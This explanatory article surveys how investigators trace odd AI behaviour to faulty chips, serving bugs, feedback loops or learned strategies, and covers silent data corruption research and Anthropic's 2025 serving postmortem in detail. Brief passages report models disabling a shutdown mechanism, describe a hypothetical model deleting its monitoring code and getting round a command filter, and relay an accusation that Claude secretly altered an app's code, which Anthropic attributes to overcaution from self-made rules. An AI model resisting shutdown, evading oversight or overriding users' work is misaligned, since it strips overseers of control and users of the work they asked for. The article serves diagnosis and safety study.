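# Diagnosing unexplained behaviour in AI systems: hardware faults, feedback loops and learned strategies

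## What can make a learning system behave oddly, and why does the cause matter?

Fault diagnosis for AI systems means tracing an unintended output or action back to its cause. A single output often has several possible causes. Suppose a chatbot answering an English question in English puts the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of a sentence. The software that runs the model may be misconfigured. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that a misconfiguration could put this greeting into English answers from its Claude models. A defective chip may also have caused arithmetic errors. Or every machine may have worked as designed, and the model itself gives foreign words too high a probability. *OLA* (2026), a study of how models answer people who mix languages, found stray words in Chinese or Cyrillic script inside answers to Korean-English questions,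 with the meaning intact. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points of confusion in texts chosen to provoke such slips. At those points, the wrong-language candidate was the most likely one 56.74% of the time in Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

Bilingual models sometimes switch between Chinese and English while they reason. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a switch can help the reasoning, harm it or make no difference. The user sees the same foreign word in all three cases. Where switching helped, training could have reinforced it because it led to right answers.

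### Training a model and running it

A large language model is a network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far (the context), the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling software then draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the context, and the process repeats. Most systems discard the least likely tokens before drawing. In top-p sampling, the method that Anthropic describes, the software keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Because the draw is random, something with a probability of one in a thousand at each token will turn up about once in a thousand-token answer even when the system is working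 normally, so a single odd word is weak evidence of a fault.

The weights come from training. In pre-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes as a run of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the network processes billions or trillions of examples. For a language model, the task is to predict the next token of existing text. A number called the loss measures how badly it did. If the network gave the correct token a probability p, the loss is −ln p: about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The gradient tells the training software how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and the software nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, the update is

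new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient).

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an arithmetic error in one step can affect every later step.

Two further kinds of training usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, developers apply the same procedure to a smaller set of chosen examples written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a scoring procedure gives each one a reward. A reasoning model's rollout includes its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The update then makes the tokens of well-rewarded rollouts more probable. Nobody supplies a correct text to copy. Any feature that regularly accompanies a high reward becomes more frequent, including features that the reward's designers never thought about.

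Serving, or inference, means running a finished model for its users. The weights stay fixed during serving, but nearly everything around them can change: the chips, the sampling code, the instructions the developer puts before the user's question, the filters and the tools. The *International AI Safety Report* makes this distinction between the model (GPT-5, in its example) and the system (ChatGPT, which combines several models with an interface, web access and other components). The same model can also run on different kinds of hardware. Claude, for example, runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each kind needs its own optimised code.

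Reinforcement learning uses a fast serving engine to produce rollouts and a separate training engine to compute updates, as *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The two engines use different low-level routines and numerical precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical.

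### The candidate causes

A hardware fault is a defect or malfunction in a physical component. Faults are harder to diagnose when they cause silent data corruption, in which hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the cases seen in large training runs to latent defects that show only under certain conditions or after enough stress on the machine.

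A serving fault is an error in the software or configuration that runs a trained model. It changes the model's outputs but not its weights.

A feedback loop is a path by which a system's outputs become part of its later inputs or training data. The path can be short, as when a model's first paragraph becomes context for its second, or longer, as when a model's outputs become training data for the next model.

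A habit is a learned regularity in outputs that serves no aim, such as overusing a word. A learned strategy is a learned tendency to choose actions for what they achieve, and it holds across situations and responds to incentives. This definition makes no claim about an inner life. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, similarly treats a model's motivations as simple factors that help explain its behaviour in many contexts. A strategy may be harmless. A harmful action may be a mistake, if the model didn't realise the action was unwanted, or misalignment, if it did.

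When a model uses foreign words, it can be hard to tell habit from strategy. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the purposeful switching of bilingual speakers with language confusion, an unintended slip into the wrong language. A slip can help by luck, so a useful switch isn't necessarily strategic. Switching that becomes more frequent where it helps would be evidence of a strategy.

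### Where the cause sits and how it got there

The terms "hardware fault" and "serving fault" identify where a cause is now, while "feedback loop" describes how something got there. Habits and strategies are both in the weights, but neither term identifies what put them there.

Biologists have long distinguished between different questions about the causes of behaviour. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen separated the mechanism that produces an animal's behaviour from the development of that behaviour over its life, and he also asked about its function and evolution. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies this scheme to AI. Mechanism becomes the internal process that produces the behaviour, and development becomes the datasets, architecture and training methods through which the machine acquired it.

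Computer engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard 2004 reference by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as a departure from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the judged or supposed cause of the error. Many errors never cause a failure, for instance because a later calculation overwrites them. The taxonomy classifies faults by eight criteria, including whether a fault arose during development or use and whether it lies inside or outside the system. A learned habit is awkward to classify this way because it arises during development, but no engineer wrote it into the code.

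| Cause | Where it sits when the odd output appears | How it got there | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | The chip, and possibly the weights of any model trained on it | Manufacturing defect or wear | Remove the machine; redo the affected training |
| Serving fault | Serving software or its settings | A change of code or configuration | Roll back the change |
| Feedback loop | The context or the training data, and later the weights | Reuse of the system's own outputs | Cut the loop and clean the data |
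| Habit | The weights | Data or rewards that favoured the pattern | Correct the data or reward and retrain |
| Learned strategy | The weights, with incentives in the context | Training that rewarded what the actions achieved | Retrain the model and restrict what it can do |

Several rows can apply to one incident, because some describe where the problem is and others describe how it began. Ma and colleagues trained identical models on healthy and defective machines, and the weights drifted apart until the models settled on different solutions. A model trained on a defective machine would still differ when run on a healthy chip. The damage doesn't always last. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates, and the size of the first deviation is a poor predictor of which will happen. Feedback loops also change the weights, and the best-known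 example is the frequent use of the word "goblin" by several of OpenAI's models.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a model that handles text, images and sound, describes a longer chain of causes. During reinforcement learning, an occasional token had a probability above 0.4 in the engine that sampled it and as little as 0.01 in the engine that trained on it, while the other tokens in the same sequence differed by about 0.001 on average. The report attributes this to mismatches in hardware or numerical precision. Because the model was trained on the rollouts containing these tokens, the mismatch affected its weights, and training collapsed.

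The same distinction matters in a dispute from late 2026. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking app Keeper, accused Claude of secretly rewriting code so that the app ignored its members' stated skin-tone preferences. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied sabotage. He said that some such reports looked like overcaution, because in long tasks Claude can hold too firmly to rules it has made for itself. If so, the rule is in the context, where a user can ask Claude to remove it, but the tendency to keep applying it is in the weights, which would fit his remark that several models show it. Playtech.ro's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, a Romanian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, describes two other kinds of limit that Anthropic has acknowledged.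 For two days after releasing a model called Fable 5, the company restricted answers to certain AI research tasks at serving time, and it later trained some capabilities that could speed up AI development out of Fable 5.2. A frustrated user could mistake any of these for sabotage. The public evidence doesn't settle the Keeper case, and Claude's own apologies don't help because, as the software founder Drew Breunig pointed out, a chatbot may accept blame even for a justified decision.

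### What each cause calls for

The remedies differ so much that a wrong diagnosis can waste a lot of effort. Cloud operators withdraw a defective machine once it fails their tests. If they catch the corruption it causes immediately, they can also save the training run. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights by recomputing the latest training step. A fault in the system that serves the model needs only a rollback, and retraining the model would leave the fault in place.

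When bad data causes odd behaviour, developers need to fix the process that produced the data. *No Second Run* (2026), an account of two pilot training runs, describes how developers used AI agents to trace repetitive or template-like answers back through six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages. They changed the stages at fault and tested the model again. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a similar repair, in which the company also removed the reward that had favoured the word "goblin".

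Sometimes a model behaves oddly because its instructions were unclear, and the model itself needs no repair. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites an investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The behaviour disappeared once the prompt clearly stated that the shutdown instruction took priority. If the models had been using a strategy to avoid shutdown, clearer wording would have been a weak defence. The essay makes the same point with a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple text filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough, but a model that meant to escape oversight would get round the filter, and the developer would need more demanding safeguards.

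Even the Thai greeting needs different treatment in different cases. *Language Confusion Gate* proposes masking tokens from unwanted languages just before sampling, without changing the weights. This is practical because a token in the right language was among the top three candidates 99.29% of the time. But masking tokens in a model's reasoning might also remove helpful language switches. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied more than 80,000 reasoning traces and found that semantically accurate switching was associated with correct answers and dense switching with wrong ones. This correlation doesn't prove that the switches caused the success, but it is reason enough to find out what a switch is doing before blocking it.

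On 1 October 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside specialists were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problem behaviour, many of them from tests built to provoke it (*OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей*, 2026). Nobody can investigate each of these at length, so it helps to know which causes are common. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) studied failures reported by users of open models and found that the likeliest root causes of 239 cases of incorrect functioning lay in the users' own environment or configuration. People who install models themselves probably make more configuration errors than a large laboratory does, so the proportions may not carry over, but ordinary explanations still deserve an early look.

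### Four comparisons

To tell the causes apart, investigators change one thing and hold the rest still. Four comparisons do most of the work:

- Same weights, other hardware: if the odd output disappears in a reference run, which repeats the computation on trusted hardware or software, the cause lies in the original machinery.
- Other weights, same hardware: if an earlier or unrelated model shows the same oddity on the same machines, the weights are an unlikely culprit.
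- Same model, changed context: a counterfactual test alters one feature of the prompt or environment and shows whether the behaviour depends on it.
- Same measure over time: a sudden jump points to whatever changed that day, and a slow climb across model versions suggests something in training.

The mismatch between the two engines of reinforcement learning shows how exact such comparisons can be. Let q be the probability that the serving engine gave to a token when it sampled it, using the weights of that moment. By the time the training engine processes the token, its weights may have moved on, and it gives the token a probability p(new). One extra calculation, the training engine run with the old weights, yields p(old), and the gap divides into two parts:

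ln p(new) − ln q = [ln p(old) − ln q] + [ln p(new) − ln p(old)].

The first bracket is the difference between the serving and training engines when both run the same weights, and the second is the difference between two sets of weights on the same engine. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, the part due to the engines stays roughly constant during training while the part due to the weights grows. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a serving engine that matches the training engine exactly, which sets the first bracket to zero. Experiments using this engine for the reference run identified numerical mismatch by itself as a significant trigger of training collapse.

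All four comparisons assume that the measuring equipment works. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which sets out a method for testing models on particular applications, lists cases where it didn't. In one, the results counted a network outage as 109 failed units. In another, a faulty test input crashed a database, so the units after it never ran. The paper's procedure is therefore to check the logs for outages, then try to reproduce the defect without a model, and run more repeats if the result is inconclusive.

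## How do faulty chips change what a model learns?

Large training runs use thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic, so hardware failures are routine. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), Meta reported a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours while training on 16,000 GPUs. A failure that stops the job is easy to notice, but with silent data corruption the job continues, and wrong numbers can end up in the model's weights.

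### Faults and flipped bits

A transient fault is a passing error on a sound chip, such as a bit flipped by a particle from cosmic radiation. A permanent fault is a lasting physical defect. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces permanent faults to manufacturing flaws that escape factory tests, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. In the simplest case, one point in the circuit is stuck at 0 or 1. Other defects slow a signal slightly, so that the right value arrives too late, but only at certain voltages or clock speeds. These faults are called intermittent because the errors come and go even though the defect is always there.

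How much harm an error does depends largely on which bit it hits. Many models train in bfloat16, a format that stores a number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa, which holds the digits after the leading 1. The value is

± 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent code − 127).

The number 0.5 is 1.0 × 2^−1, so its exponent code is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top mantissa bit turns 0.5 into 0.75. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the code to 254, and 0.5 becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38.

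According to *TrainSDC*, flipping exponent bit j (counting from zero at the low end) from 0 to 1 multiplies a value by 2^(2^j). Flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor, which usually matters less because a number near zero adds little to a sum. Gradients are mostly small numbers with many zeros in their exponents, so flips tend to enlarge them. To counter this, *TrainSDC* multiplies the loss by 2^15 before computing the gradients and divides the gradients by 2^15 before the weight update. The update stays the same, but more of the gradients are in a range where a flip shrinks them during the period when they are vulnerable.

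Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted the inputs of matrix multiplications in a model with 60 million weights, one bit position at a time. Only errors in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Some raised the final loss, and errors in the highest exponent bits produced NaN ("not a number"), the code that chips return for an undefined result such as infinity minus infinity.

### How common corruption is

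Ma and colleagues cite two older figures. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) describes Aegis, a detector that monitored ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Meta's six interruptions work out at one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but that rate counts only interruptions. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents showed up as training failures, so a count of interruptions probably misses most of the corruption. ByteDance's rate fell as engineers removed bad hardware, with 13 incidents in the first half of the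 period and five in the second.

Cloud operators try to find defective machines before customers do. The platform that supplied Ma and colleagues with hardware stress-tests the communication links and computing units of each newly installed machine. It then trains a small language model on the machine and compares the results with stored correct values. It repeats the tests whenever a customer returns a machine, but this means that machines aren't retested during a training run that lasts for months. Some of the defective machines in the study had passed their first tests and begun to fail later.

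*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, another quarter within two months, and 40% only after about a year. Once a GPU had started to make errors, it usually made more of them over time. The GPUs showed normal temperatures, clock speeds and counts from error-correcting codes, which guard stored data against flipped bits.

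Standard stress tests often miss faults like these. ByteDance reports that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's diagnostics on eight machines with known faults and caught two. They attribute this partly to selection, because all eight had already passed an earlier round of screening, and they cite a rate of about 70% from previous work at the company. Many faults also appear only with particular inputs. One faulty GPU made mistakes in matrix multiplication only when the numbers fell within certain ranges. When Lei and colleagues trained a small model on that GPU 50 times with identical settings, only one run went wrong. Another GPU passed every offline test after a reboot, but the same memory fault returned a month later.

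### Fifteen defective machines

To find out what such hardware does to a model, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed the fleet's tests because of silent data corruption and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, and the researchers confirmed that all 15 healthy machines gave bit-for-bit identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the defective hardware.

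Errors accumulate, which makes it hard to see where they start. In two sets of experiments, the researchers therefore corrected the defective machine at set points. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Under computation synchronisation, the healthy machine compared the two machines' outputs after each part and overwrote the defective machine's values with its own. The next part started from correct inputs, so any new mismatch had to originate there. Parameter synchronisation let errors run through an entire training step before copying the healthy machine's weights to the defective one. A third set of experiments used no correction.

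The first method yields two measurements. Mismatch frequency is the share of output values that differ from the correct ones. Mismatch severity is the average size of the error relative to the correct value, |wrong − right| / |right|, taken over the values that differ. Both varied widely. In the forward pass (the computation of the model's predictions), 2.9% of the attention outputs were wrong on Node 11, the worst machine, compared with about four in a billion on Node 4. Three machines made no errors at all in this test. Errors often came in bursts separated by long error-free stretches. Even rare errors could be very large. At its worst, Node 9's average error in attention was 119 times the size of the correct value.

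Much of this washed out within a training step. For each machine, the researchers computed the worst ratio of noise to signal in the gradient,

largest value over all steps of ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖,

where g is the correct gradient, g′ is the one from the defective machine, and the double bars stand for the overall length of a list of numbers. The highest ratio was 0.051, on Node 11, and every other machine stayed below 0.04. Even in the worst step, then, the true gradient was about twenty times larger than the error.

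When the errors were left uncorrected, the models' weights drifted apart while their loss curves stayed practically identical. The model on Node 13 matched its healthy partner exactly until about step 450, then diverged quickly. Oddly, models on machines with very different error rates drifted at similar speeds. Ma and colleagues conclude that the hardware only starts the divergence and the training process amplifies it. If they're right, the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of how faulty a chip is, because a tiny, harmless difference in rounding might grow in the same way.

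The fine-tuning results suggest that faulty chips usually do little harm, with one exception. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on six multiple-choice tasks. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task, the model from the healthy machine scored 90.8%, and most of the defective machines produced models within about a percentage point of that. Those models disagreed with the healthy one on up to about 6% of questions, slightly less than the 6.7% of answers that changed when the researchers shuffled the training data on healthy hardware. But the model from one defective machine, Node 6, scored zero because its loss spiked near the end of training, with no time left to recover. Other machines had earlier spikes and still produced normal models, and on another task, OpenbookQA, none of the machines had a spike.

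The harm a faulty chip does therefore also depends on the task and the point in training. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used real defective hardware, found that the harm correlates strongly with how stable the training is and with the model's region of the loss landscape, which is the surface formed by the loss across all possible weights.

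The study probably overstates the usual exposure to hardware errors, because each model trained entirely on one defective machine, whereas in a large run a single bad machine works alongside thousands of good ones. The synchronisation had the opposite effect, because it slowed the machines down and made errors rarer. Node 14 seldom produced errors when the researchers checked every part of every layer, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they checked once per step.

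The defective machines produced different weights, some different answers and one ruined model, none of which resembles a new habit or strategy. The researchers measured loss and accuracy, so they could have missed a small quirk of style, but random arithmetic errors are unlikely to make a model consistently prefer a particular word.

### Injecting errors on purpose

Real defective machines are scarce, and nobody can tell them where to fail. Researchers who want that control corrupt the numbers themselves.

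Tyagi and colleagues did this on the largest scale, with 7,664 complete training runs of two small models, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. They used the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU to simulate stuck points in its arithmetic units and memory, and recorded more than 6,000 resulting error patterns. They then replayed the undetected patterns on one of 16 GPUs during training. The fault rate, between 0 and 1, was the chance that the simulated defect would act at a given step.

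Between 57% and 76% of the runs, depending on the model and number format, ended within 1% of the normal perplexity. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and 28.54 was normal here.) The researchers chose which faults to simulate, so this range doesn't estimate how often real faults are harmless. Fault rates up to 0.01 made no detectable difference. With the 16-bit format FP16 and a fault rate of 1, the median run was still normal at 28.58, but one run in twenty ended at 192 or worse.

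The runs that went wrong did so in several ways. Some had spikes and recovered, and others had so many that the loss climbed and stayed high. In a third group, the loss settled above normal with no NaN to indicate a fault. In a fourth, the loss looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free run. Even the models that had recovered or drifted scored somewhat lower on two language tests, although these are small models and the tests are crude.

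Many training systems check the loss for NaN or infinity and skip the update when they find one. In FP16, this check turned many fatal runs into runs that spiked and recovered, but it misses the silent cases, where the wrong number remains finite. Among the runs that didn't diverge, perplexity could still end up about 600% above normal in FP16 and 400% above in bfloat16. In FP8, which uses only eight bits, a large error soon went out of range, so almost every run either crashed or ended up normal. More GPT-2 Small runs crashed in FP8 (41.9%) than in FP16 (16.7%).

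*TrainSDC* examined how the effect of an error depends on where in the network it occurs. In attention, the model compares each token's query with other tokens' keys to decide how much to draw from their values, which carry the content. Errors in values and feed-forward outputs caused large jumps in the loss that later training mostly erased. Errors in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. The softmax function turns the comparison scores into shares that add up to one, which hides the size of the error, but the model still attends to the wrong tokens and learns from the result.

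Anyone who relies on the loss curve can miss this kind of corruption. When *TrainSDC* corrupted ten values at a time in a model with the architecture of Llama 3.2-1B, the final loss was 0.0172 too high. Neither a check for loss spikes nor a check for NaN and infinity changed that figure. Recomputing the queries and keys, together with the gradient scaling and a check on the size of each layer's output, almost eliminated the difference.

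Altenbernd and colleagues built a detector that raises an alarm when the size of the weight update jumps from one step to the next. The software then computes the step again. In the 60-million-weight model, the loss was 3.50 without faults, 3.61 with them and 3.50 with recomputation. Checking added about 1% to the running time, and each missed fault set training back by roughly 30 to 40 steps. *TrainSDC* later tested the method on its own set of faults and found a smaller benefit. With ten corrupted values at a time, the method cut the excess loss from 0.0172 to 0.0108.

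In the recomputation experiment, the researchers turned fault injection off while the step ran again, so the second attempt was certain to be free of injected faults. A defective chip could repeat the error. At ByteDance, every incident that Aegis detected was reproducible on the same GPU, although the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. Recomputing on a different chip is therefore safer.

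The injection studies also differ on which half of a training step is more vulnerable. Altenbernd and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass did little lasting harm, while errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did a lot. Tyagi and colleagues found that forward errors were among the most damaging and errors in the weight gradients among the least, partly because averaging over 16 GPUs dilutes an error on one of them. Altenbernd and colleagues used one GPU, so their gradient errors were not diluted. They also point out that averaging does not protect against an enormous value, since one infinite gradient makes the average infinite.

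Injected faults can show what an error of a given size does in a given place, because the experimenter knows exactly what changed. They can't show how often such errors occur, and their pattern may differ from that of real errors. *TrainSDC* flips four random bits in randomly chosen values, whereas a real fault that Lei and colleagues traced to one execution unit produced wrong values in a regular grid, mostly in groups of four. Real faults also depend on the data, as with the GPU that failed only within certain ranges, but a simulated fault that strikes with a fixed probability does not. The models in these studies have at most 1.3 billion weights. Experiments on defective hardware are a better guide to what usually happens, although injections are more useful for explaining why.

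### Catching errors as they happen

Checksums offer a way to test a calculation without repeating all of it. Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices, A and B, to get C. Adding up each row of C should give the same answer as adding up the rows of B first and multiplying A by the result, and the second route is much cheaper. In symbols, with **1** standing for a column of ones,

C**1** = A(B**1**).

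Ma and colleagues tried this on their defective machines but couldn't detect errors reliably, because low-precision arithmetic rounds so heavily that the two sides differ even on a good chip. Aegis avoids this problem by computing the sums in 32-bit precision, which modern GPUs already use inside their matrix units. With 16-bit sums, an injected error had to be about 10,000 times larger for the check to catch it as reliably.

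Aegis also compares the results of calculations that the training software already repeats. To save memory, many systems discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. If the two versions differ by even one bit, something is wrong. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents. Aegis as a whole slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because it applied the checksums to just a sample of operations. Lei and colleagues know of one faulty GPU that it missed and acknowledge there may be others.

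### What caused the spike?

Most teams have less information. They see the loss rise sharply and have to work out whether the cause is a faulty chip, a problem with the batch (the group of examples used in one step), or something else. Garbled text, for example, can produce a large gradient even when the chip computes it correctly.

The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also cause trouble on healthy hardware. Most large models use a version of Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight. With the settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used, and leaving out some minor corrections,

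m = 0.9 × (previous m) + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × (previous v) + 0.001 × g²

change in the weight = −(learning rate) × m / √v.

When the gradient is steady, m/√v is about 1. If one gradient G is far larger than those before it, m becomes about 0.1G and √v about 0.032G, so the weight moves 3.2 times as far as usual. If gradients of that size continue for ten steps, the factor reaches about 6.5, because v adjusts much more slowly than m. After the surge, v stays high for hundreds of steps and the updates are too small. The arithmetic is the same whether the large gradient came from a broken chip or a strange document, so the loss curve alone can't show which was the cause.

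Engineers usually limit the damage by clipping, which scales down any gradient whose length exceeds a set limit. Altenbernd and colleagues found that clipping prevents the worst outcomes. However, if a gradient's length is infinite, the scaling factor is zero, so the software discards the whole batch and updates the weights using only momentum from earlier batches. Without clipping, v became infinite and learning stopped.

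Low precision is the remaining possible cause. Near 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so 1 + 0.003 rounds back to 1. Adding 0.003 a second time still gives 1, but adding the two small numbers together first gives a total of about 1.008. These rounding errors can build up if they tend to go in the same direction. The experiments with a zero-mismatch serving engine, mentioned earlier, showed that purely numerical differences can trigger a collapse in reinforcement learning.

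**Replaying on other machines.** The first test is to return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and rerun the same steps. Lockwood's *Silent data corruption* recommends this when a spike or a NaN appears. Zheng and colleagues describe how engineers at ByteDance started ten runs from one checkpoint. The first two spiked, the next two didn't, and four of the later runs spiked at different steps. A bug or a bad batch would normally cause a spike at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected hardware, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

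It took ten runs because ordinary training doesn't repeat exactly. The order of additions affects the total, as the example with 0.003 shows, and that order can change with the timing of operations or the route data takes between machines. In one of ByteDance's comparisons, moving from 64 to 128 GPUs changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did, so a replay on fewer GPUs can easily mislead.

Deterministic replay removes this noise by fixing the random seeds, the low-level routines and the order of communication. ByteDance reports that this reduces speed by less than 0.01% and cuts debugging time by 70%. Its diagnostic system, SDCHunter, has handled 40 incidents. It first splits the cluster into two halves that process the same batch, then compares short fingerprints of their results at the boundaries between groups of layers. Training can resume once engineers remove the group of GPUs whose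 results differ. SDCHunter then replays the faulty step on that group and on a healthy one to find the first number that differs and the GPU that produced it.

Checking every operation from the start would be too slow, since training would take nearly eight times as long. It can also hide the fault. The error rates of two defective GPUs fell when Zheng and colleagues added heavy monitoring.

A mismatch doesn't always mean the hardware is faulty. Aegis once raised an alarm over a bug in the training software, which had written data outside its allotted memory. Unlike a chip defect, a bug like that should reappear when the software runs on healthy machines. Engineers also commonly mistake hardware faults for software bugs, and can spend weeks on the resulting crashes. In another ByteDance case, a chip miscounted some tokens, and the program later crashed at a correct line of code.

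A faulty chip can also pass a replay. If a defect shows up in 1% of replays, it takes about 300 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Some of ByteDance's defective GPUs failed in as few as one replay in 100 million. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a GPU fails in one replay in 10,000, finding it through repeated runs alone would use nearly three times as much computing as training the model.

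**Replaying with other data.** If the spike returns on healthy machines, the next step is to test the same weights with a different batch, and the same batch with different weights. Both tests are needed because a spike that disappears with a new batch may still depend on the weights. Google's engineers tried both after repeated loss spikes in PaLM, a large language model from 2022. Skipping the batches around a spike avoided it, but the same batches caused no spike when training started from a different checkpoint. The spikes came from the combination of that data and those weights, so deleting the documents as "bad" would have been a misdiagnosis.

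Running the same step in 32-bit arithmetic shows whether rounding is to blame. This test is best run on machines that have already passed a replay, because a different number format uses different circuits. Zheng and colleagues closely examined four defective GPUs. All four multiplied matrices correctly in 16-bit formats, but three made errors in 32-bit, so on those three the run expected to be more accurate would have been the wrong one. In another case, a fault affected only a GPU's matrix unit, so any change of precision that moved the work to another unit would have removed the error and made precision look like the cause.

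If the spike persists after all of these changes, the optimiser is the most likely cause. Lowering the learning rate or resetting the optimiser's running averages should then remove the spike.

| Cause of the spike | Same step on healthy machines | Same weights, other data | 32-bit arithmetic on healthy machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip | Disappears | On the faulty chip, may return at irregular steps | No spike to explain |
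| Bad batch | Returns | Disappears | Returns |
| Optimiser | Returns | May return, perhaps a few steps later | Usually returns |
| Low precision | Returns if the routines are the same | May return | Disappears |

The table is designed for a single cause, but often there are two. A rounding error may lead to a spike only because the optimiser is already taking steps that are too large. Either higher precision or a lower learning rate will then remove the spike, so the tests can't settle whether to call the rounding error or the step size the cause.

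## How can a fault in serving a model pass for a change in the model?

Users of a chatbot see only its answers, so if those get worse, they can't tell whether the company has released a weaker model or the software that runs the old one has developed a fault. In August 2025, Claude's users began to complain about its answers, and late that month Anthropic opened an investigation. In a post-mortem published on 17 September, Anthropic attributed the decline entirely to three faults in its serving systems and said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

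### Three faults at once

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started mistakenly sending some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers being prepared for a context window of one million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the share rose. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it reached 16%.

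About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. A small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one go to the wrong server. In practice, misrouted requests came in clusters because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually did too. Some users therefore had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

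The other two faults appeared in late August and affected servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. One was a misconfiguration that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as the Thai greeting described earlier. The other came from the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip.

| Fault | Models affected | Dates | Typical symptom | Remedy |
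|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed on 4 September | Poor answers, often several in a row | Correct the routing |
| Corrupted token probabilities | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September; 28 August for the Opus models | Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code | Roll back the change |
| Compiler error in choosing the likeliest tokens | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both); rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | The same prompt works once and fails the next time | Roll back, then use an exact method |

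### How the likeliest token disappeared

Signs of the compiler fault appeared in December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the software chooses tokens, and at zero it should always choose the most probable one. The engineers added a workaround.

They later found that two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision. The model computed its probabilities in bfloat16, but the chip's vector processor works natively with 32-bit numbers, so the compiler had converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. As a result, operations that should have selected the same token as the most probable could select different ones.

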